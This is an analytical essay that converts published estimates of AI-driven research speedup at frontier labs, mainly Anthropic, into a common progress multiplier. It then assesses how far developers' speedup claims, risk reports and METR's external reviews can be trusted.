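The table lists the published estimates of the speedup at a frontier laboratory. "Productivity" marks staff polls that did not make clear which kind of uplift to report.

| Date | Who | Quantity | Compared with | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Frontier researchers | Software progress | No AI from after 2022 | Survey of four | 1.15 |
| December 2024 | *AI 2027* authors | Software progress | No AI from after 2023 | Judgement | 1.05 |
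| September 2025 | Anthropic staff, Sonnet 4.5 | Productivity | No AI | Survey of heavy users | 1.25 |
| January 2026 | Greenblatt | Engineering uplift | No AI | Judgement | 1.4 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic staff, Opus 4.6 | Productivity | No AI | Survey of under 20 | 2 |
| Early April 2026 | Greenblatt | Engineering uplift | No AI | Judgement | 1.6 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic staff, Mythos Preview | Productivity | No AI | Poll of 130 | 4 |
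| April 2026 | Greenblatt | Researcher uplift | No AI | Judgement | 1.55 |
| July 2026 | Kwa | Researcher uplift | Work before AI coding tools | Growth in code output | 2.5 |
| July 2026 | Rush | Researcher uplift | Work before AI coding tools | Kwa's method, counting code for less | 1.6 |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic staff, Mythos 5 | Productivity | No AI | Poll | 6 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Coding uplift | No AI | Judgement | 2 |
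| By August 2026 | Greenblatt | Researcher uplift | No AI | Judgement | 1.7 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, private report | Overall progress | Pace without AI | Internal analysis | Just under 2 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | Overall progress | Probably an earlier pace | Internal analysis | At least 1.5 |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | Overall progress | An earlier pace | Benchmark index | 1.7 |
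| October 2026 | Anthropic staff, best internal model | Productivity | No AI | Slack polls | 12 |
| November 2026 | METR | Overall progress | Pace before October 2025 | Benchmark index | 1.9 |
| November 2026 | Cotra | Researcher uplift | No AI | Working back from a doubling | About 10 |

### One unit

The progress multiplier is the most convenient common unit because some of the estimates already use it and the rest can be converted to it in one or two steps. Greenblatt's formula, with compute held fixed, converts researcher uplift directly into the multiplier. Kokotajlo's coding uplift must first be converted into researcher uplift, which requires assuming that coding took half of researchers' time and that extra code can partly replace other work (an elasticity of 1). The calculation treats the staff polls as if they measured researcher uplift.

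Estimates of overall progress convert the other way, to a software multiplier. If software supplies two thirds of progress, an overall speedup of *p* due to AI requires a software multiplier of (3*p* − 1) ÷ 2. The Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and METR figures compare the present with the past, which can include gains from other causes, so the calculation attributes 80% of each increase to AI. That share is METR's rough estimate for October 2026. The third column shows how much the multiplier changes if the exponent on labour is 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.55.

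| Estimate | Progress multiplier | With exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, late 2024 | 1.15 | | 1.10 |
| *AI 2027*, December 2024 | 1.05 | | 1.03 |
| Staff, September 2025 | 1.13 | 1.07 to 1.17 | 1.09 |
| Staff, February 2026 | 1.46 | 1.23 to 1.62 | 1.31 |
| Staff, April 2026 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.6 | 1.76 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 1.27 | 1.14 to 1.36 | 1.18 |
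| Kwa, July 2026 | 1.66 | 1.32 to 1.90 | 1.44 |
| Rush, July 2026 | 1.30 | 1.15 to 1.39 | 1.20 |
| Staff, mid-2026 | 2.7 | 1.7 to 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 1.21 | 1.11 to 1.27 | 1.14 |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | 1.34 | 1.17 to 1.45 | 1.23 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Just under 2.5 | | Just under 2 |
| Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.55 | | At least 1.36 |
| Haiku 5.5 card | 1.74 | | 1.49 |
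| Staff, October 2026 | 3.9 | 2.1 to 5.7 | 2.9 |
| METR, November 2026 | 1.92 | | 1.61 |
| Cotra, November 2026 | 2 to 3 | | 1.7 to 2.3 |

Cotra's row shows the software speedup she started from instead of her figure of 10, because that figure already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find and the formula does not.

### Why 12 does not fit

The October polls imply a multiplier of 3.9, about twice the 1.92 that follows from METR's assessment. If the polls are right about researcher uplift, the formula gives labour too much weight, because an uplift of 12 yields a multiplier of 1.92 only if the exponent on labour is about 0.26. Anthropic's April statement that a doubling would take an uplift of around 40 implies nearly the same exponent, 0.25. Ho and Whitfill's spending figures suggested a slightly higher one, 0.33.

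If the formula is right instead, the true uplift in October was about 3.3 and staff overstated it almost fourfold. In April, Greenblatt had described how such an error could arise. He thought people could answer as high as 20 when their real gain was 1.6.

If research gets harder as it advances, that may explain part of the gap without either error. METR's figure compares current progress with an earlier pace, while the polls ask about a month's work without AI. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year and AI has nearly doubled that pace for six months. Software is then about 1.7 times better than it would have been. If research gets harder in proportion (β = 1), people working without AI would now make slower progress than before, and the true multiplier is about 3.2, which corresponds to an uplift of about 8. Staff would then have overstated their gain by a factor of 1.5,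 the same as the developers in METR's early-2025 trial. The match may be a coincidence, because the six months and the value of β are both assumptions.

The polls are the weakest evidence here, so they are a poor reason to abandon the formula. But an uplift well above 3.3 is entirely possible.

### Disagreements that remain

Converting the estimates to the same units removes one apparent disagreement. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is higher than Greenblatt's 1.7, but it covers only coding, so it converts to a lower multiplier. The two agree if AI also makes the non-coding half of the work about 1.45 times as fast. Kokotajlo used Greenblatt's figure as evidence, so he presumably saw no conflict.

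The April dispute remains unresolved. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 and the staff's estimate of 4 both concern labour, so no choice of exponent reconciles them. The difference is about how much value people get from AI. The wording of the poll may explain some of it, but only better measurements inside the company could settle the rest. Kwa's estimate of 1.66 and Greenblatt's of 1.34 also differ, though the gap is smaller than the uncertainty about the exponent.

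The largest remaining gap is between the outside forecasters' August estimates and METR's November assessment. The three months between them explain only a little of it. At Kokotajlo's rate of growth, a coding uplift of 2 in August becomes about 2.5 by November, which raises his multiplier from 1.21 to about 1.29, while METR's central figure implies 1.92.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported, however, that METR's own figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. If AI caused 80% of the increase, 1.4 implies a multiplier of 1.44, close to Greenblatt's. The 1.4 figure reflects something closer to the whole field's pace, so it isn't simply a better estimate of Anthropic's. But Todd noted that Anthropic had lagged on the Epoch index before 2026, and some of its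 rapid rise may have been catching up.

### Who changed their minds

Most of METR's team came to accept a marked acceleration during their weeks at Anthropic. Cotra called their report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thought it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected. Thezvi changed his views only slightly because he had already believed the statements from inside the labs.

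Anthropic revised its position the furthest. In April it judged that it needed an order of magnitude more uplift to reach a doubling, and by 10 November it had declared the threshold met. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis of its speed. If the report includes an estimate of the pace without AI, outsiders could compare it with METR's 80%.

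The figures from Greenblatt and Kokotajlo date from before METR's assessment, so they do not show whether either has changed his mind since.

### Laboratories without an estimate

Nearly every row in the table concerns Anthropic. OpenAI has published success rates, agent use and what its researchers say they would give up to keep their agents, but no estimate of the speedup. The researchers' answers to hypothetical questions about giving up staff or chips imply a multiplier of roughly 1.2 to 1.3, but OpenAI has not claimed this figure.

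The code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is public. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the changes merged by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treated these estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Because Codex is a product, its code is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI's researchers improve their models.

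Google has reported the share of code that AI writes, but only for the whole company. Greenblatt's guess that DeepMind gains much less than its rivals is therefore almost the only estimate for that lab, and he gave no number. Meta and xAI have published no figure that could be converted into a speedup.

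## How far developers' own claims can be trusted

Most of what outsiders know about research speedups comes from the companies doing the research, above all Anthropic. It publishes figures in system cards, risk reports and a share prospectus, and has reasons to make some high and others low.

### Reasons to go high and reasons to go low

A large speedup impresses investors. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering that KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* described as possibly the biggest ever. High figures also support a political argument. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to slow its improvement of AI models, and his case is stronger if progress is already accelerating.

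Anthropic's safety policy gives it a reason to understate its progress, because a doubling of the pace of progress due to automation crosses a threshold in the policy. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. These measures cost money and probably slow researchers down.

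These duties could have been heavier. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complained that version 3 of the policy had abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. A company has a strong reason to find that its speedup is 1.9 rather than 2.1 if the higher figure would force it to stop training, and a weaker reason if it would only have to tighten its security, which it might have done anyway.

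Amodei answered Calvin with a list of choices that had hurt Anthropic, including strict filtering of biology questions, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In a later essay, he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Thezvi, discussing that essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted that the losses were substantial but thought circumstances had forced several of the choices. The list is some evidence that Anthropic will accept losses on principle, but none of the choices on it concern how the company reports its own speed.

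### The February report

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed this part of the report in May, with access to some non-public material. It agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it.

METR objected mostly to a survey of staff who used the model. It criticised the survey's framing and said that there were too few respondents and that the answer options were too coarse. In a hypothetical survey, 16 employees all say that the model could not replace a junior researcher. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and 17% of its staff disagreed, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result. An employee whom the model barely helps would also give the same answer as one whom it makes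 three times as productive.

METR made a related objection to the whole argument, saying Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. A progress multiplier of 2 doesn't require a model that can replace anyone, so a survey about replacement could fail to detect it.

Anthropic also counted one missing answer as negative. Leaving that person out would raise the limit in the example only from 17% to 18%, but the mistake is worrying because it suggests that the company did not carefully check evidence that suited it.

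In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of evidence that came later, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Readers who trusted the report were therefore right about the risk, but its evidence was not strong enough to justify that trust. METR later updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, but its verdict on the evidence stayed the same.

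METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, offer finer answer options and report leading indicators, which change early. The private version of the next risk report included such indicators. METR's advice may have helped, though Anthropic might have collected them anyway.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the research speedup below 2x, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors. Brinsa compared the public version with the private one, which gave a central estimate just below 2x and said the true figure might be higher.

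The public wording matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. METR had calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. If the true speedup was as uncertain as METR's later range of 1.3 to 3, and that range covers 80% of the probability, an estimate of 1.97 leaves a 48% chance that the speedup was above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which reduces the chance, perhaps to a third. A reader of the public version could reasonably have put the chance much lower.

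In its November review, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But it thought they could plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold by then, and according to KSL, it wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The threshold can be crossed while the risk is still low, because an early warning should come before the danger. The threshold also counts as crossed if a doubling is expected, and with an estimate just under 2 in July and better models in training, it was easy to expect one within months.

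Anthropic had also changed the threshold since its previous risk report, and it listed the change in the same document where it judged itself against the new wording. Since the July revision, AI that merely keeps progress steady no longer crosses the threshold. Readers comparing the company's verdicts over time have to check which wording each was based on.

Anthropic also deserves some credit here. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post about the August report, thezvi wrote that he had at first been sceptical of these reports but found that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Outsiders also know about the gap between the two versions only because Anthropic showed METR the private one, which a company determined to hide its estimate would be unlikely to do.

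### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic was less open with the evidence for METR's wider assessment in November. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In the reply that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish added that the information was commercially sensitive and that giving rivals a roadmap would worsen the risks METR worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing the pros and cons.

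The risk of helping rivals is a good reason to hide methods. If most of the gain came from one way of using agents to build training environments, a rival who learned of it could copy it within weeks. But knowing that Anthropic's speedup is just under 2 doesn't help anyone reach 2, which makes this risk a poor reason to hide an estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review of the August report, yet METR published the 1.97 figure. So by November Anthropic evidently did not consider such a number too dangerous to publish, and secrecy is a weak explanation for leaving it out in August.

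The roadmap argument also does not apply to readers who would keep the material confidential, since Anthropic would not have to publish its methods. Thezvi supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wanted Congress to see METR's full report. Another evaluator could also read the report and say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions.

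McCandlish said that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his own, including that development could accelerate further by default. He promised that Anthropic would publish a report on its speed "in the coming weeks", which would also cover where the company stood relative to its safety policy and describe new safety and security measures. The report did not appear to be public by early December. By then Anthropic had told investors that it had met the threshold, so outsiders learned the company's conclusion before they could read its analysis.

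### How independent is the evaluator?

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL, but AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also needs for its other research. This gives METR some reason not to offend the companies, though it does not seem to have stopped METR from criticizing them, since it publicly criticized both risk reports.

METR also depended on Anthropic for information. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR thought these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring acceleration. Their help probably improved the assessment, but it also meant that METR saw some of the evidence through the company's own analysis. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain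 about it too.

A review published without redactions may still rest on less evidence than a redacted one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. They saw far less of Anthropic's confidential data than METR did for its November assessment, so the company had less to redact. The November assessment drew on eleven weeks of access, and most of its best evidence was redacted.

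A veto also means that the public may see only the reviews a company finds acceptable. If a company vetoed the harshest of every three reviews, the published ones would make it look better than it is. METR expected different terms in future. For the November reviews, it was allowed to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least know when something important is missing.

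### A forecast about code

Forecasts are easier to check than estimates because their outcomes eventually become known. For example, in March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

If he meant all code, he was wrong, since AI was writing only half of Google's new code just after the six months ended. If he meant Anthropic's own code, the share was close to 90% only if throwaway scripts are counted.

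Anthropic's later figures give a better date for the milestone. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, and according to the prospectus, it made more than 90% of contributions in September. If contributions are roughly comparable to merged code, Anthropic, which had the best access to Claude, took about 18 months to reach the milestone, three times the upper end of Amodei's forecast.

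The forecast was still closer than a confident sceptic's would have been, because the share at Anthropic rose more than tenfold in little over a year. One missed date is too little evidence to decide how far to discount Amodei's predictions in general. Even a correct forecast would not have revealed the company's progress multiplier, because the share of code does not measure how much research has sped up.

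### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also predicted that by September 2026 the company would have AI able to do research at the level of an intern, according to The Information. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged the result. Anyone could compare Amodei's forecast with other companies' figures, but checking OpenAI's claim requires the company's own data.

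The claim is believable by OpenAI's definition, which is limited to well-defined work under human direction. People intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, but this does not refute the claim, because human interns also need help.

The claim is modest. If agents had succeeded at half of the tasks of that length, and people had intervened in 55% of those successes, the agents would have finished only about 22% of the tasks alone. OpenAI's November figures for unaided success are similar. OpenAI's definition also sets no required success rate. It requires a system that "can" do such tasks, which might mean succeeding nine times in ten or one in five, and systems would have met the lower bar much earlier.

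OpenAI's method also leaves some room for error, because OpenAI dropped sessions whose outcome its classifier could not determine. If agents clearly succeed in 40 of 100 sessions and clearly fail in 40, with 20 uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 60%.

OpenAI's statements about speed were more careful than its headline claim. It warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures for agent use. It reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached their highest level since records began in January 2025, but noted that available compute had also grown a great deal. It also said that many staff believed agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but gave no number or baseline, so no later measurement could show that claim to be wrong.

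### Five tests

These cases suggest four things to check in a developer's claim. The first is the baseline, since a claim to be faster can be tested only if the company says what it is comparing against. The second is which quantity was measured. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in productivity in the same month for which METR measured roughly a doubling in the pace of progress, and both could be true. The third is whether the method is published, which lets readers find mistakes such as the missing answer in the February survey. The fourth is outside access, which matters most when the company can't publish its evidence. Its value depends on what the outsiders could see and say.

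The last test is whether the claim costs the company anything. The table applies all five to the main cases.

| Claim | Baseline | Quantity | Method | Outside access | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: 90% of code within months | Not needed | Share of code, unclear whose | None given | Outsiders can count some code | None |
| Anthropic, August 2026: speedup below 2 | Pace without AI | Overall progress | Partly public | METR read the private version | None, since it avoids the duties |
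| OpenAI, September 2026: research intern | Not needed | Ability to do tasks | Partly public | None reported | None named |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026: 12 times as productive | No AI | Unclear | Informal polls | METR saw internal surveys | None |
| Anthropic, November 2026: threshold met | Set by its policy | Overall progress, partly expected | Analysis promised | METR's eleven weeks | Brings the duties, but may please investors |

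When admitting a large speedup brings extra duties, a company's admission is stronger evidence than its denial. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a reader thinks a company's speedup is equally likely to be above or below 2. A company above 2 admits it only half the time, because of the duties that follow, and a company below 2 claims a doubling 5% of the time. If the company announces a doubling, the chance that its speedup is above 2 rises from 50% to 91%. If it denies one, the chance falls only to 34%.

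A developer's claim that AI has doubled its pace of research progress deserves less trust when saying so attracts investors. If companies with multipliers below 2 claimed a doubling 30% of the time, an announcement would raise the chance that the multiplier had really reached 2 to only 63%.

Anthropic's statements fit this pattern closely. It reported a figure below 2 in a safety document and a doubling to investors. However, a company can be liable under American securities law for leaving important risks out of a prospectus, so its lawyers have a reason to disclose that a threshold has been crossed even when that is debatable. METR had also published an estimate of about 2, five days earlier, which would have made a denial hard to defend. METR had expected no marked acceleration, so its estimate is better evidence of the doubling than the prospectus is.
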